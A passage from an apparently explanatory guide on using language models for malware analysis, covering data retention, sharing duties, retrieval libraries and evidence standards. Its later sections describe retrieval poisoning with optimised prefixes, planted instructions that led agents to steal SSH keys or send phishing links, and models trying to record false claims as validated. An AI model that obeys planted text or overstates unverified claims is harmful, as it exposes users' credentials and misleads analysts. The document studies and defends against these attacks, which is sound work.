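|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days in misuse logs | Prompts stay out of those logs | Uploaded files, until someone deletes them |
| Anthropic API | Up to 30 days | No storage after the answer | Flagged conversations, for up to two years |
| Gemini Developer API | 55 days | Google removes the content before logging | Prompts used with Google Search, for 30 days |
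| Gemini on Google Cloud | Up to 90 days, if flagged as suspicious | Depends on the contract and settings | Search queries made from prompts, for up to three days |

Anthropic's documents differ on how long it normally stores data. According to *API and data retention*, Anthropic does not keep conversations by default, except with its strongest models. *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives the 30 days in the table. A company should plan for the longer period.

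Zero retention covers only some features. Anthropic's version excludes the Files API, which stores uploaded files, and the code execution tool, whose data Anthropic may keep for up to 30 days. An analyst who uploads a sample and has the model examine it with Python, as Bukhteyev did in ChatGPT, would want to use both. Anthropic warns customers not to rely on the API to block features that the arrangement doesn't cover, so a request can succeed and still leave a stored copy of the sample.

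Which data may be sent also depends on the model. Anthropic requires 30-day storage for its strongest models, including Claude Fable 5.2, so an ordinary zero-retention arrangement doesn't cover them without special permission. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announces a newer arrangement that lets the customer keep the monitoring data in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Automated systems still search that data for misuse, but send any warnings to the customer's staff.

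### Malware that looks like misuse

Providers check prompts for signs of malware development, and a prompt full of decompiled malware may trigger those checks. Malware analysts are therefore probably more likely than other customers to have their prompts flagged. Providers keep flagged prompts longest, and people may read them.

According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, its staff can't normally read stored conversations with these models. A small group of approved reviewers can read flagged conversations, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Under an ordinary zero-retention arrangement, Anthropic may still keep a flagged session for up to two years. If OpenAI needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk, it can withdraw zero retention for particular models after notifying the customer in writing. Its staff may then read content that its classifiers flag.

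An attacker could trigger such a check on purpose. The request for a nuclear weapon in UAC-0099's script was probably meant to make a model refuse, but it might also get the session flagged. The provider could then store the victim's data for much longer than the company expected. No public report describes this happening, but the risk is a good reason to remove private data even from prompts covered by zero retention.

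Flagging can also interrupt the work, because Google Cloud may ask a customer to explain flagged prompts and can suspend access if the problem continues. A malware team should therefore tell its provider about its work in advance and have another way to continue an urgent investigation.

Some providers offer special access for security work, which should reduce refusals but can mean more logging. For example, when a customer uses Claude Opus 4.7 or later on Google Cloud through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, Google Cloud stores every prompt and answer for up to 30 days. Other use of the same model there is exempt from this rule. Google's Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) also involves up to 30 days of logging, but the logs stay inside the customer's environment.

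### Other companies in the chain

A provider may pass data to subcontractors. OpenAI, for example, uses a Cloudflare service to decrypt requests sent to its US and European addresses. Connecting other software to the model adds more recipients. If the model uses another company's MCP server, that company's storage rules apply to whatever the server receives.

Buying a model through a cloud company changes the terms again. OpenAI's approval for zero data retention does not carry over to its models on Google Cloud, where the customer needs a separate approval. To use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 on Google Cloud, customers must agree to share prompts and answers with Anthropic for misuse monitoring. Anthropic says the stored data stays in Google's environment, so a company with strict data-handling duties should ask both Google and Anthropic what the sharing involves.

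### What others see on VirusTotal

VirusTotal shares what people upload. As VirusTotal's *How it works* explains, more than 70 scanners and blocklisting services examine submissions, and these partners receive the results. The public can see the reports, and paying customers may obtain the file itself. VirusTotal's *Historic Terms of Service* (2021), since replaced, told users to upload only samples they wished to share publicly and gave VirusTotal an irrevocable licence to distribute the contents. VirusTotal removes files uploaded by mistake, but it can't recall copies that customers have already downloaded.

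An attacker can notice an upload without seeing who made it by searching every day for the hash of their own program. Once a report appears, the attacker knows that somebody has found the program, and if they sent it to only one company, they also know which company found it.

Milenkoski, Madabushi and Kinion found in *Contagious Interview* that North Korea-aligned groups monitored VirusTotal and other services for evidence that defenders had discovered their servers. MITRE (2025) reports that attackers have replaced indicators less than a week after a blog post mentioned them.

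It is less clear how often an upload causes an attacker to change course. MalwareJake's *opsec vs virustotal* (2014) describes several incident-response cases its author worked on in which someone had uploaded samples. The attackers went quiet in every case, but the author calls this circumstantial, and there was no comparison with cases without uploads. The North Korea-aligned groups made only limited changes, although they knew that defenders could detect their servers.

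In 2021 SANS Internet Storm Center advised analysts to search for a file's hash before considering uploading it. A search doesn't submit the file, and a match gives the analyst a free report. The search may still be visible to others, because VirusTotal offers some customers data on how often people look up files in its collection.

VirusTotal's *Private Scanning* describes a paid alternative. VirusTotal doesn't share privately scanned files outside the customer's organisation and usually deletes them after 24 hours. The customer gets sandbox and other results but no antivirus verdicts. Colleagues with access to the service can see the report unless someone restricts it. The customer can choose whether the sandbox connects to the internet. If it does, the malware may contact its server and alert the attacker, even though the upload was private.

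If every sample is kept private, other companies that may be facing the same malware can't learn from it. Publicly uploading a common program that was sent to thousands of people reveals little about any one victim and helps the rest.

### Sharing limits and legal duties

Companies often receive information about attacks from partners who limit its further use. They usually mark it with the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams:

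- **TLP:RED** is for the named recipients only.
- **TLP:AMBER** allows sharing within the recipient's organisation and with its clients, where they need to know. **TLP:AMBER+STRICT** excludes the clients.
- **TLP:GREEN** allows sharing within the wider security community, but not publicly.
- **TLP:CLEAR**, formerly TLP:WHITE, sets no limit.

ThreatDown's *Why you shouldn’t automate your VirusTotal uploads* warns that uploading a document marked green, amber or red breaks the sharing limits set by those markings and can get the company removed from the partner's list. Companies that automatically upload every email attachment may do this without noticing.

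A hosted model under a business contract is a harder case. It is arguably similar to the hosted email service through which the report probably arrived, since neither provider is meant to use the contents for its own purposes. But an AI provider may flag security material and have its staff read it, which the partner may not have expected. A company should keep TLP:RED material away from hosted models and ask the partner whether it may send TLP:AMBER material. It should also keep the TLP label attached to every passage in its library of past reports. Otherwise a retrieval system could copy a passage from a restricted report into a prompt without its label.

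Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, names, email addresses and often IP addresses are personal data, even inside a malware sample. To send them to an AI provider, a company needs a lawful basis and a contract governing how the provider handles them. It should send only what the task requires. Companies may also owe confidentiality to their clients. Anthropic's customers told it that when they add a provider to the list of firms that hold their data, they have to notify clients and update contracts.

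Zero retention does not satisfy every such duty. For US health data, Anthropic offers a separate arrangement with its own list of permitted features. Anthropic's tool for fetching web pages, for instance, can qualify for zero retention but not for the health arrangement. If a sample from a hospital contains patient records, the analyst has to check the health arrangement's list.

### Local models

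A company can avoid sending extracts to an AI provider by running an open model on its own computers. Apvrille and Nakov connected r2ai to such models through Ollama, a program for running them locally, and mention confidentiality as a reason. Their best results in early 2025 came from Anthropic's hosted Claude models, but some open models also gave useful answers. Hosted and open models have both improved greatly since then, so a company should compare current ones on samples it already understands.

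They also suggest running an open model on a rented cloud machine, which costs about two euros an hour. This avoids the AI provider's terms, but the extracts still leave the company for the cloud provider's machine.

A local model can be misled like any other. Crawford and colleagues developed their deceptive text on an open model, and an attacker who guesses which open model a company uses can download it and test a sample on it privately. A misled local model can also misuse its tools, so it needs the same isolation and approval checks as a hosted one. If it can browse the web, it can still leak private data.

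### Searches that leak data

A model that looks something up may include data from the sample in its query. For example, if it searches the web for an unfamiliar server name from the company's internal network, the search engine receives that name. On the Gemini Developer API, Google stores the prompt, its context and the answer for 30 days whenever the model uses Google Search, and customers can't turn this off. Google Cloud recommends another product, Web Grounding for Enterprise, to customers who need zero retention.

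Fetching a page can identify the company if the attacker has given each victim's copy of the malware a different web address. Looking up the server's name may be enough if the attacker also runs the system that answers the lookup. An attacker can also plant a rare phrase in a sample, publish a page containing that phrase and wait for visitors who searched for it.

Retrieval from a private library can also leak data. Many systems find related documents with an **embedding**, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. If a hosted service computes the embeddings, it receives the text of every query and every document in the library. OpenAI allows zero retention for its embedding service, but not for its hosted document stores, which keep their contents until the customer deletes them. A company that runs its language model locally should check that its embeddings are computed locally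 too.

Ordinary software can reduce these leaks by allowing searches only for approved kinds of text, such as hashes and the names of public Windows functions. It can also check each query against a list of internal names before sending it.

### A decision for PrintSync.exe

Suppose PrintSync.exe also contains a block of settings with the company's file server name, an employee's user name and a working password. The attacker has evidently been inside the network already and probably built the program for this company. The analysts want to use a hosted model to check whether one function opens the browser's password store. Their account has the standard 30-day data retention.

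| Item | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| File hash | Search for it on VirusTotal | Somebody may have analyzed the file, and a search doesn't upload it |
| Whole file | Keep inside | It contains a password, and an upload could alert the attacker |
| The function's code | Send, with internal names replaced | The model needs it to answer the question |
| "browser_credential_export_enabled" | Send unchanged | The function uses it, and it contains nothing private |
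| "Component of Merrow Endpoint Guard" | Keep inside for now | It is irrelevant to this function and could bias the answer |
| Note to the AI, with its web address | Keep inside, and report it | The model doesn't need it, and may follow it |
| File server and user name | Replace with INTERNAL_SERVER_1 and EMPLOYEE_1 | The model needs to know only what kind of thing each one is |
| Password | Replace with PASSWORD_1, and have the employee change it | The attacker already has it |
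| Sandbox report | Send only the lines about files the program opened, with the same replacements | The rest describes the company's network |

Leaving out the note also protects the tools, because a model can't fetch an address it has never received. But analysts still have to read the note themselves and keep it as evidence.

Each replacement removes some evidence. The server's real name shows that the attacker knew the network, which is the best sign that this is a targeted attack. If the analysts replaced it with "[REMOVED]", the model might describe a program made for one victim as ordinary malware. A label such as INTERNAL_SERVER_1 still shows that the program refers to an internal server, and using the same label everywhere preserves the fact that two functions contact the same machine.

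Some values can't be replaced without breaking the analysis. If the program uses the server's name as a key to decrypt its next stage, a decryption script that uses a placeholder for the name will fail. The analysts can have the model write the script with the key left blank, then fill in the real value and run the script on their own isolated machine. They should check the output for private data before sending any of it to the model.

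Replacing the password with its hash would be a mistake. Although a hash hides the contents of a large file well, anyone who has a password's hash can hash millions of likely passwords and look for a match.

Automatic redaction also misses text it can't recognise, such as the file server's name when the malware stores it in encoded form. A capable model may decode the name and include it in a web search, so the redaction filter has to check each tool result and outgoing query as well as the first prompt. The company's logs will contain the same private data and need similar protection.

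The analysts keep the original file and a list of the replacements inside the company. When a claim in the model's answer depends on something they replaced, they check it against the original. One such claim would be that the program would run on any computer.

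## How can retrieved documents and stored notes mislead the model?

Retrieval lets a model search a company's old reports, case notes and samples. The search may return an old mistake or text that an attacker wrote, and the model may treat either as established background.

### How the search works

Before anyone asks a question, software splits each document in the library into pieces, because a whole report covers too many subjects to match one question well. It stores each piece with its embedding, a list of numbers that represents the piece's meaning. When a question arrives, the software computes the question's embedding and looks for the closest ones in the library.

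Most systems measure closeness by cosine similarity. If q is the question's embedding and d is the embedding of a piece, the score is (q · d) / (|q| |d|). It equals 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and is near 0 when they are nearly perpendicular. The software adds the text of the highest-scoring pieces to the model's input.

In *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Explainable Malware Analysis*, Ng and Milani Fard (2026) split text into pieces of 1,024 tokens. Neighbouring pieces shared 100 tokens, so a sentence cut off in one would usually be complete in the other. Their software ignored any piece that scored below 0.5.

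The retrieval score does not depend on who wrote a document, when they wrote it or whether it is true. A correct report and a false one about the same malware can therefore match a question equally well.

The library described in *LCC-LLM* (2026), a study of malware attribution, gives an idea of what analysts search for: profiles of known malware families, catalogues of attackers' techniques and of software weaknesses, and documentation on how legitimate programs use Windows functions. A model can use these to relate a sample to a known family, name a technique, or judge whether a program uses a Windows function in an unusual way.

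### Searching for similar functions

A library can also hold code. Karbab (2026), in *Quantifiable Uncertainty*, describes MAGMA, a system that compares a program's functions with functions from files already labelled malicious or benign:

1. Ghidra and Radare2 turn the program into assembly language and decompiled code.
2. MAGMA selects five of the most complex functions. For each, it computes one embedding from the assembly language and another from the decompiled code, and joins the two.
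3. It retrieves up to ten similar functions, at most five from malware and five from harmless programs. Each must have a similarity of at least 0.70.
4. Five copies of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, read the matches and vote "malicious" or "benign". Random variation in how the copies choose words lets them reach different answers.
5. If the votes conflict too much, MAGMA sends the file to an analyst.

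MAGMA measures conflict between the votes by their entropy. If p is the share of "malicious" votes, the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). A unanimous vote gives 0, a 4–1 vote gives 0.72 and a 3–2 vote gives 0.97. The limit is 0.80, so a 3–2 vote always goes to an analyst. MAGMA also multiplies the share of "malicious" votes by the similarity of the matches, so agreement among weak matches counts for less.

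Karbab used 40,814 programs, 70% for the library and 20% for the final test. MAGMA's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 98.4%, and it sent 4.2% of files to analysts. Without retrieval, the language model scored 79.6%. A simple vote based on the labels of the retrieved functions, with no language model, scored 95.8%. Most of MAGMA's accuracy therefore comes from its library, and Karbab assumes that no attacker can alter it. The test didn't measure what would happen if some labels were false.

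A label applied in good faith can still mislead the model. Karbab describes the stored functions as verified malicious code, but in the experiment they were selected from labelled files by their complexity. A malicious file also contains ordinary code, such as a compression routine, which could enter the library as an example of malware. This may help explain MAGMA's false alarms, which often involved harmless programs with compression or encryption code. Other false alarms involved network-diagnostic tools whose code resembled what malware uses to contact its server.

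### Naming techniques

Analysts often describe malware with ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of attackers' techniques. *Malaika* (Qian, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that searches this catalogue while analyzing Android apps. One agent examines the code and may search only after it has observed a specific behaviour. The search returns ten candidate techniques, and the agent may report one only if it matches that behaviour. A second agent reviews the match, and the agent that writes the final report can't add techniques.

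The researchers tested Malaika on 20 malware samples with DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model, and repeated the test without the catalogue search. The table gives averages over three runs.

| | With the catalogue search | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct techniques | 75 | 45 |
| False techniques | 37 | 97 |
| Precision | 67.6% | 31.7% |
| Recall | 24.6% | 16.0% |

The catalogue search mattered far more than the reviewing agent, whose removal raised the number of false techniques only from 37 to 40. Some techniques counted as false may be real, because the researchers compared the answers with published descriptions of each malware family, not with an expert's analysis of each sample. In one app that they checked by hand, one of Malaika's three "false" techniques was real but missing from those descriptions. Another was an error. The app asked for permission to draw over other apps, and Malaika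 reported that it captured what users typed, but nobody found code that did so.

Ng and Milani Fard had less success with a broader task, explaining 1,702 VirusTotal reports. They retrieved from 26 documents, including ATT&CK, general guidance and lists of malware families. They scored each explanation by its similarity to one that GPT-5.1 had written without retrieval, with 1 meaning identical. Retrieval lowered DeepSeek-R1's score from 0.862 to 0.858. A smaller OpenAI model scored 0.841 without retrieval, 0.818 with retrieval using one embedding model, and 0.849 using another.

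They conclude that loosely related passages distract a model that already has enough evidence. The measurement can't establish this, because a correct and useful fact from the library would also make an explanation less like GPT-5.1's. Their advice to skip retrieval when the file's own report answers the question is still sensible, since every retrieved passage could mislead the model. Malaika's narrow question, which technique matches an observed behaviour, is also less likely to retrieve irrelevant text than a general request for background.

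### Four misleading matches

Suppose that the analysts search their library for anything related to PrintSync.exe and find four entries:

| Entry | What the model might conclude | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A blog post that describes PrintSync.exe as a harmless part of Merrow Endpoint Guard | The file is benign | The attacker wrote the post |
| A two-year-old report that links a server address in the file to a known group | That group made the file | The address now has a different owner |
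| A nearly identical function from a known malware family | The same people wrote both programs | Both copied the function from public code |
| A note from an earlier case that attributes a similar file to Merrow | The company has confirmed the product name | The note repeats a string from the earlier sample |

An honest mistake can also put a false report in the library. If VirusTotal's mistaken verdict on the Hopper decompiler component had gone into a library as a finished report, a search could have returned it for every later version of that component. Such a mistake may be harder to notice than a planted post, because it comes from a source the company has good reason to trust.

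Indicators of compromise go out of date quickly. The model may match an old address and blame its innocent new owner, or it may find no match in an outdated list and take that as a sign that the file is safe. Catalogues also go out of date. Qian and colleagues built their index from version 18.0 of ATT&CK and say that it must be rebuilt when a new version appears.

Similar code shows that two programs are related in some way, but not that the same people wrote them. The source code of Shai-Hulud is now public, so a close match to it no longer points to its original authors. A search would also match FRUITSHELL's comment with copies of it in other attackers' scripts, even though the scripts are otherwise unrelated.

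The fourth entry is the hardest to recognise, because the attacker's words have become part of the company's records. The string extractor correctly records "Component of Merrow Endpoint Guard" from the earlier sample. A model writes "appears to belong to Merrow Endpoint Guard" in its summary, which software saves as a case note. Months later, a search returns the note while another model is examining PrintSync.exe. The company's note agrees with a string in the file, but both come from the attacker.

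A misleading stored note can keep causing harm long after the case has closed. *AgentCanary* (2026), a set of security tests for agents, describes the same risk for shared web pages and documents, where an attacker needs to poison one only once to affect later runs and possibly several agents.

### Getting planted text into the results

A planted document has no effect unless the search returns it. Many earlier prompt injection tests skipped this step by putting the text directly into the model's input. Chang, Bao and colleagues tested retrieval in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (USENIX Security 2026), using 11 public collections of up to 8.8 million documents each. They planted one text for each question and checked whether it appeared in the top five results.

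The text on its own never ranked in the top five results. The researchers then added a short prefix, usually of ten tokens, solely to bring the text's embedding closer to the question's. To find the prefix, their program generated 5,000 random candidates, kept the best-scoring fifth, and made the tokens in those more likely in the next round. After 30 rounds, the prefix put the text in the top five nearly every time in most collections. In two harder collections, prefixes of about 15 tokens usually did so more than 80% of the time.

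The search cost as little as $0.21 per question with a commercial embedding service. The attacker needed access to the embedding model, but not to the library or the language model. An attacker who guesses the wrong embedding model will often fail. When the retriever used one OpenAI model, prefixes made with other models got the text into the top five results in at most 30% of tests. But prefixes made with that OpenAI model worked at least 60% of the time on seven of the eight models tested, including the OpenAI model itself.

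The size of the collection made no clear difference to the attack, but it was harder when many genuine documents closely matched the question, because the planted text had to outrank them. A malware library may therefore be most vulnerable in the first days of a new malware family, when it is most needed but contains few genuine reports on that family.

The attacker also has to know roughly what the user will ask. Rewording the questions reduced the attack's success by less than ten percentage points in most collections, and preparing the prefix for several wordings eliminated that drop. Malware analysis could make the question easier to predict, because software often builds the search from the sample's own strings. An attacker could put a rare phrase and a false story in one sample, wait for the company to save a summary, and then use the phrase again in a second sample. The second sample's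 strings would be a natural match for the saved summary, though Chang and colleagues did not test this.

#### From retrieval to action

Chang and colleagues also tested whether agents acted on the planted text. They used a collection of real emails from the energy company Enron, ten ordinary questions about them and one planted email per question. In one test, the planted email contained an instruction to run a program that stole the user's SSH keys, which give access to other computers. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024. The table shows how often the two versions of the attack that used an optimised prefix succeeded in stealing the keys.

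| Model | One agent | Several agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2–4% | 72–80% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 22–26% | 36–42% |

GPT-4o seemed cautious when it worked alone, but not as part of a team of agents. The researchers suggest this is because the agent that runs code never sees the email. It receives a Python program from another agent and has no reason to reject it. But they also rewrote the planted text for the team, so the number of agents may not explain the whole difference.

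Results varied just as much between tasks. A single GPT-4o agent sent a phishing link to all the user's contacts in 92–98% of runs, but gave the attacker's chosen answer to a question in only 2–16%. Newer models might do better or worse at either task. But the risk in the team's design doesn't depend only on the model. A malware lab would face the same risk if one agent searched old reports and another ran scripts.

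Simple filters did little to stop the attack. A language model assigns low probability to text with an artificial prefix, so a filter can flag improbable text. But when Chang and colleagues repeated the planted text several times, it scored as more probable than the genuine documents. They did not test systems that combine embeddings with keyword search or use a second model to reorder the results, either of which might make the attack harder.

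### Documents can't grant permissions

*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes indirect prompt injection as a mismatch between a text's influence and its source's authority. Retrieval can produce this mismatch even when every document in the library is genuine, because the attacker influences which of them the search returns.

Suppose the company has a guide to ransomware, malware that encrypts files and demands payment. The guide tells analysts to download the malware's next stage and block its servers. An attacker could fill PrintSync.exe with phrases typical of ransomware so that the search returns this guide. If retrieved instructions could enable the download and blocking tools, the attacker would have enabled both without writing any instructions to the model.

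The company should therefore set the agent's tools and permissions before the search begins. The guide may give the model a reason to request a download, but the request has to pass the same authorisation check as any other. If the agent has no download tool, nothing it retrieves should give it one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) similarly notes that nobody can hijack an agent into sending email if it has no way to send it. The company should also keep files that define tools or contain the agent's standing instructions outside the searchable library, and let only administrators change them.

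### A test of stored notes

RARE-Bench, the benchmark of harmless programs with planted text, includes a small test of notes that a model saves and later retrieves. Santos-Grueiro tested two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and an April 2026 version of GPT-5.5, on eight programs, for a total of 16 cases. Each program contained text that suggested a false claim.

In 8 of the 16 cases, the model tried to save the claim as validated. A check outside the model blocked this, and the software stored all 16 notes as hypotheses and labeled them as from an untrusted source. When the models retrieved the notes with their labels, all 16 still had both labels.

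That result mainly confirms that the software copied the labels correctly. A further rule, State Gate, is meant to stop a model from upgrading a hypothesis to a validated claim without new evidence. No model tried to, even when given the note as plain text without labels, so the test can't show whether State Gate works or whether the labels affect a model's behaviour.

Santos-Grueiro also gave the models new evidence that supported the claim. The models ended with a validated claim in 11 of 16 cases with labeled notes and 8 of 16 with unlabeled notes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The test covered only one round of saving and retrieving, whereas a working library may pass the same claim through many summaries over several years.

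The most useful finding for a company is that half the notes would have entered the library as validated without a check. Correcting a claim before it enters the library is much easier than finding every later case that relied on it.

### Controls for the library

A company should keep text from samples in one store and reports that a person has reviewed in another. It can search both, but the software should return the results under separate headings. Unreviewed notes need a third store. They are worth keeping because they may be the only information available during a new attack, but the model should use them only as leads, not as support for a verdict.

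Every entry also needs labels. For the earlier note about Merrow, they might be:

| Label | Value |
|---|---|
| Case | 118 |
| Recorded by | String extractor, then summarised by a model |
| Who controls the content | The sample's author |
| Status | Hypothesis |
| Evidence | One string in the earlier sample |
| Who may read it | Analysts working on case 118 |
| Last checked | 4 August 2026 |

Labels showing an entry's source and whether it has been validated have to stay attached to every piece when the software splits a document, just as sharing labels do. If a model summarises several entries, the summary should keep all their sources and be labelled a hypothesis at first, even if some of the entries were validated. The labels should be stored in a database that the model can't edit. Santos-Grueiro warns that once a system reduces such records to plain text, a later check can't reliably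 reconstruct them.

The software can use the date to handle outdated entries. For example, it could stop returning server addresses that nobody has checked for 90 days, or return them with a warning. Hashes don't need such a limit because a hash always identifies the same file, although the verdict on that file may change.

The software should apply access limits before it searches. If the analyst working on PrintSync.exe is not allowed to read case 118, the search should exclude that case's entries. Asking the model to keep them secret is not enough, because planted text could cause it to reveal them. The limits should be based on the analyst's access rights and any sharing label on the original report. These limits would also have kept the note about Merrow out of this analysis, although an analyst with access to both cases could still retrieve it.

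When someone finds a bad entry, deleting the original document won't remove all of it. The library may still hold pieces of the document, their embeddings, and summaries that other models wrote from it. The company needs to delete or correct all of these, and block the source if it would send the document again at the next update. It should keep one copy outside the searchable library as evidence. If it has recorded which entries each analysis retrieved, it can find the verdicts that relied on the bad entry and check them again.

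## When does the evidence support a claim about a sample?

A library that separates validated claims from hypotheses needs a rule for deciding which is which. The same rule should limit what a model may state as fact in a report, because a colleague may block a server or wipe a computer based on it. The evidence needed depends on the claim. For example, one string is enough to prove that a file contains a certain phrase, but even a hundred strings about passwords don't prove that the program steals passwords.

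### Four levels of evidence

Santos-Grueiro labels observations as present, referenced, reachable or executed, depending on how closely they are tied to the running program. The table applies these levels to the suspicion that PrintSync.exe steals browser passwords. Its last two rows are hypothetical because the analysts have so far found only a string that a function passes to a logging routine.

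| Level | Observation | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | The file contains "browser_credential_export_enabled" | The file contains this text | Whether any code uses the text |
| Referenced | A function passes the text to a logging routine | The program has code for logging this text | Whether that code ever runs, and whether any code touches passwords |
| Reachable | A chain of calls leads from the program's starting point to code that opens the browser's password store | The program can open the store under some conditions | Whether those conditions ever occur |
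| Executed | A sandbox recorded the program opening the store | The program opened the store in that run | Whether it copied the passwords or sent them anywhere |

Evidence at a higher level helps only if it concerns the claim. A sandbox might record PrintSync.exe running its logging routine, which would put the credential string at the highest level, but this would show only that the program logged a phrase about passwords, not that it stole any. RARE-Guard, Santos-Grueiro's set of controls, therefore has a separate rule for each kind of claim. Text alone never validates a claim about what a program can do, which may require reachable code. A claim that something happened may require a recorded event. If the evidence falls short, the software keeps the claim as a hypothesis or marks it as insufficiently supported, so the analyst doesn't lose the lead.

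The wording of a claim has to distinguish what a program can do from what it did. In MARS, Choi tells the models that networking functions can support the claim that a program is able to communicate, but not that it did. An analyst who reads "sends data to a server" in a report will search the company's network logs for the traffic, while one who reads "contains code that can send data" should first examine the sample more closely.

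### Runs in which nothing happens

A sandbox run can show that a program does something, but it can't show that the program never would. In *What Malware Actually Does*, Andam, Grant and Kaabouch (2026) submitted 6,835 malware samples to a Windows sandbox with antivirus switched off and internet access left on. Only 1,793 (26%) produced enough activity to analyze, defined as calls to at least two different Windows functions. That included 61 of 65 samples of Vidar, which steals information, but none of the 200 samples of Phorpiex, which stopped within seconds after briefly checking their surroundings. A language model that treated inactivity as evidence that a sample is harmless would have misjudged all 200.

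Harmless programs often had uneventful runs too, with 489 of 1,212 (40%) falling below the same threshold. In this collection, uneventful runs were more typical of malware than of harmless software. The two groups came from different sources, so this comparison can't serve as a general rule, but it doesn't support the assumption that uneventful runs are more typical of harmless software.

Sometimes the date alone keeps a behaviour from appearing in a run. *A Large Language Model Approach to Generating Bypass Rules for Malware Evasion*, by Sui, Noureddine and colleagues (2026), describes a sample of StealC, another information stealer, with an expiry date in April 2023 built into its code. After that date, the program quits before it contacts its server, so an ordinary run today shows no contact, although the code for it is in the file. Sui and colleagues had language models write rules that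 make a sandbox skip such checks, and the rules worked on 79% of 334 samples. Skipping a check can reveal more behaviour, but the program may have another check after it.

A search of the code can also miss things, because malware authors often compress or encrypt their code and the search covers only the parts that the tools managed to unpack. The analysts of PrintSync.exe can say that they have found no code that opens a password store, but they should also say which parts of the program they examined.

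A report on a run should likewise give the run's conditions. The evidence supports the claim "In a five-minute run on Windows 10 with internet access, the sandbox recorded no access to the password store", but not the much broader claim "The program does not steal passwords". The record also has to distinguish an uneventful run from a failed one. Choi's software records whether the program ran, failed to start or reached the time limit, and whether the monitoring tools were available.

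Adding a record of the sample running doesn't always help the model. In an exploratory test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Choi added the record of a 60-second run to evidence from the file and its decompiled code. When the model made a single pass over the evidence, the number of Windows malware samples that raised an alert rose from five of seven to all seven, while the number of Linux samples fell from six of seven to five. With so few samples, either change could be due to chance.

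### Errors made by ordinary tools

Even a correct rule gives a wrong answer if a tool has misread the file. SentinelLABS met several such errors while testing its script-based system for analyzing macOS malware. SentinelOne describes three of them:

- In a sample of the SysJoker malware, radare2 gave a path on the attacker's server as /api/req_res. The correct path, which Ghidra found, was /api/req/res. An analyst who searched the network logs for the wrong version would have found nothing.
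- In a program written in the language Go, the system at first identified a hidden server on the Tor anonymity network, with an address ending in .onion. The text actually came from the standard support code that goes into every Go program.
- Binary Ninja's version of another program's code seemed to include a command called "download". The program had only two command types, "exe" and "cmd".

The models made these errors by reasoning from faulty or ambiguous output, not because an attacker had planted anything. Anyone who read a fluent report without going back to the file would have missed the fault.

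SentinelLABS addresses this by passing the tools' findings from one model session to the next for review. The radare2 session runs first, followed by the Ghidra, Binary Ninja and IDA Pro sessions. Each session receives a table of everything the earlier sessions claimed or rejected. It compares those claims with its own tool's output, marks each one "AGREE" or "DISAGREE", and adds new findings. SentinelLABS instructs each session to act as a "highly skeptical peer" and to give a reason for every rejection.

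In a second round, called the Gauntlet, the order changes so that the Ghidra session reviews IDA's claims, the Binary Ninja session reviews Ghidra's, and the IDA session makes the final decision. Another model then writes the report and must attach an address in the program and a piece of decompiled code to every claim about what the malware can do, so that an analyst can look up the evidence.

This process caught all three errors before they reached a final report. It also saved a true finding. In a sample of WizardUpdate, only the Ghidra session initially found some lightly encrypted strings. The other sessions confirmed them when told to check whether that finding was right, but this meant they had been told what to look for. SentinelOne describes the result as a cumulative chain of evidence rather than independent votes. All the sessions also ran on Claude models, so a misreading that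 these models share could survive both rounds. SentinelOne gives examples but no error rates, so it is unclear how many false claims got through and how many true ones the sceptical sessions rejected.

#### Agents that trust their tools too much

An instruction to be sceptical is useful because agents don't reliably doubt their tools on their own. In *Towards LLM-Resistant Software Protection*, Nishizaka, Fujiwara and colleagues gave three agents 24 reverse-engineering puzzles from 2025 hacking contests, each of which required analyzing a program to work out a secret text. Four weaknesses recurred in the failed attempts, including "over-trust in observations".

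One puzzle contained a decoy function that never ran, but the decompiler's output suggested that the program used it to check its input. Several agents analyzed the function, worked out what it would accept and gave that as the solution. In another puzzle, the code had the structure of one encryption method but contained numbers typical of others, and agents repeatedly named the wrong method. The agents tended to explain away later evidence that contradicted an early conclusion, as GPT-OSS-120B did with the "Hello, World!" program.

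The decoy is a reason for caution about the level called "reachable", because a chain of calls in decompiled code is a tool's reconstruction. Nishizaka and colleagues repeated the puzzles with two of the agents after removing the decompiler, which left them with assembly language. Claude Code solved 17 puzzles, including the one with the decoy, compared with 15 when it had the decompiler. Codex solved 14 both times. Each agent had at most three attempts per puzzle, so the difference may be due to chance. Still, the agents lost little without decompiled code, so a team can reasonably have a model check an important claim against the assembly language.

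These were contest puzzles rather than malware, and the agents used models from late 2025. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes. But in a contest, the solver learns at once whether the program accepts the answer, while a false sentence in a malware report can go unnoticed for months.

### One string seen three times

A disagreement between radare2 and Ghidra exposed the wrong server path. When tools agree, a reading error is less likely, since different programs seldom garble the same bytes in the same way. But their agreement gives no reason to believe that the text is true, because four accurate tools will all extract the same false statement if an attacker writes one into the file.

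Suppose that Ghidra, radare2 and IDA Pro each report a function in PrintSync.exe that uses the string "browser_credential_export_enabled". The model's output cites all three records to support the claim that the program can open the browser's password store. The records are not independent evidence, because they come from the same bytes in the same file.

Santos-Grueiro's Provenance Gate counts such records once. For this, the software's table of observations also has to store each record's root, meaning the place in the file or the event in a run that produced it. Suppose that the team requires at least two pieces of evidence for this claim, and that its rule is loose enough to accept a mention of the string in reachable code. The software then works as follows:

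1. It looks up the three records that the model cited. If one didn't exist, the software would refuse to validate the claim.
2. It keeps the records that are the right kind of evidence for the claim. Under the loose rule, all three stay.
3. It compares the number of records with the threshold. Three is more than two, so the claim passes for now. Software without grouping would validate the claim at this point.
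4. It combines records with the same root. All three lead back to the same string, so one piece of evidence remains.
5. It combines records that have different roots but derive from one earlier source, such as two settings decoded from the same encrypted block. PrintSync.exe has none here.
6. It applies the threshold again. One is less than two, so it marks the claim as insufficiently supported.

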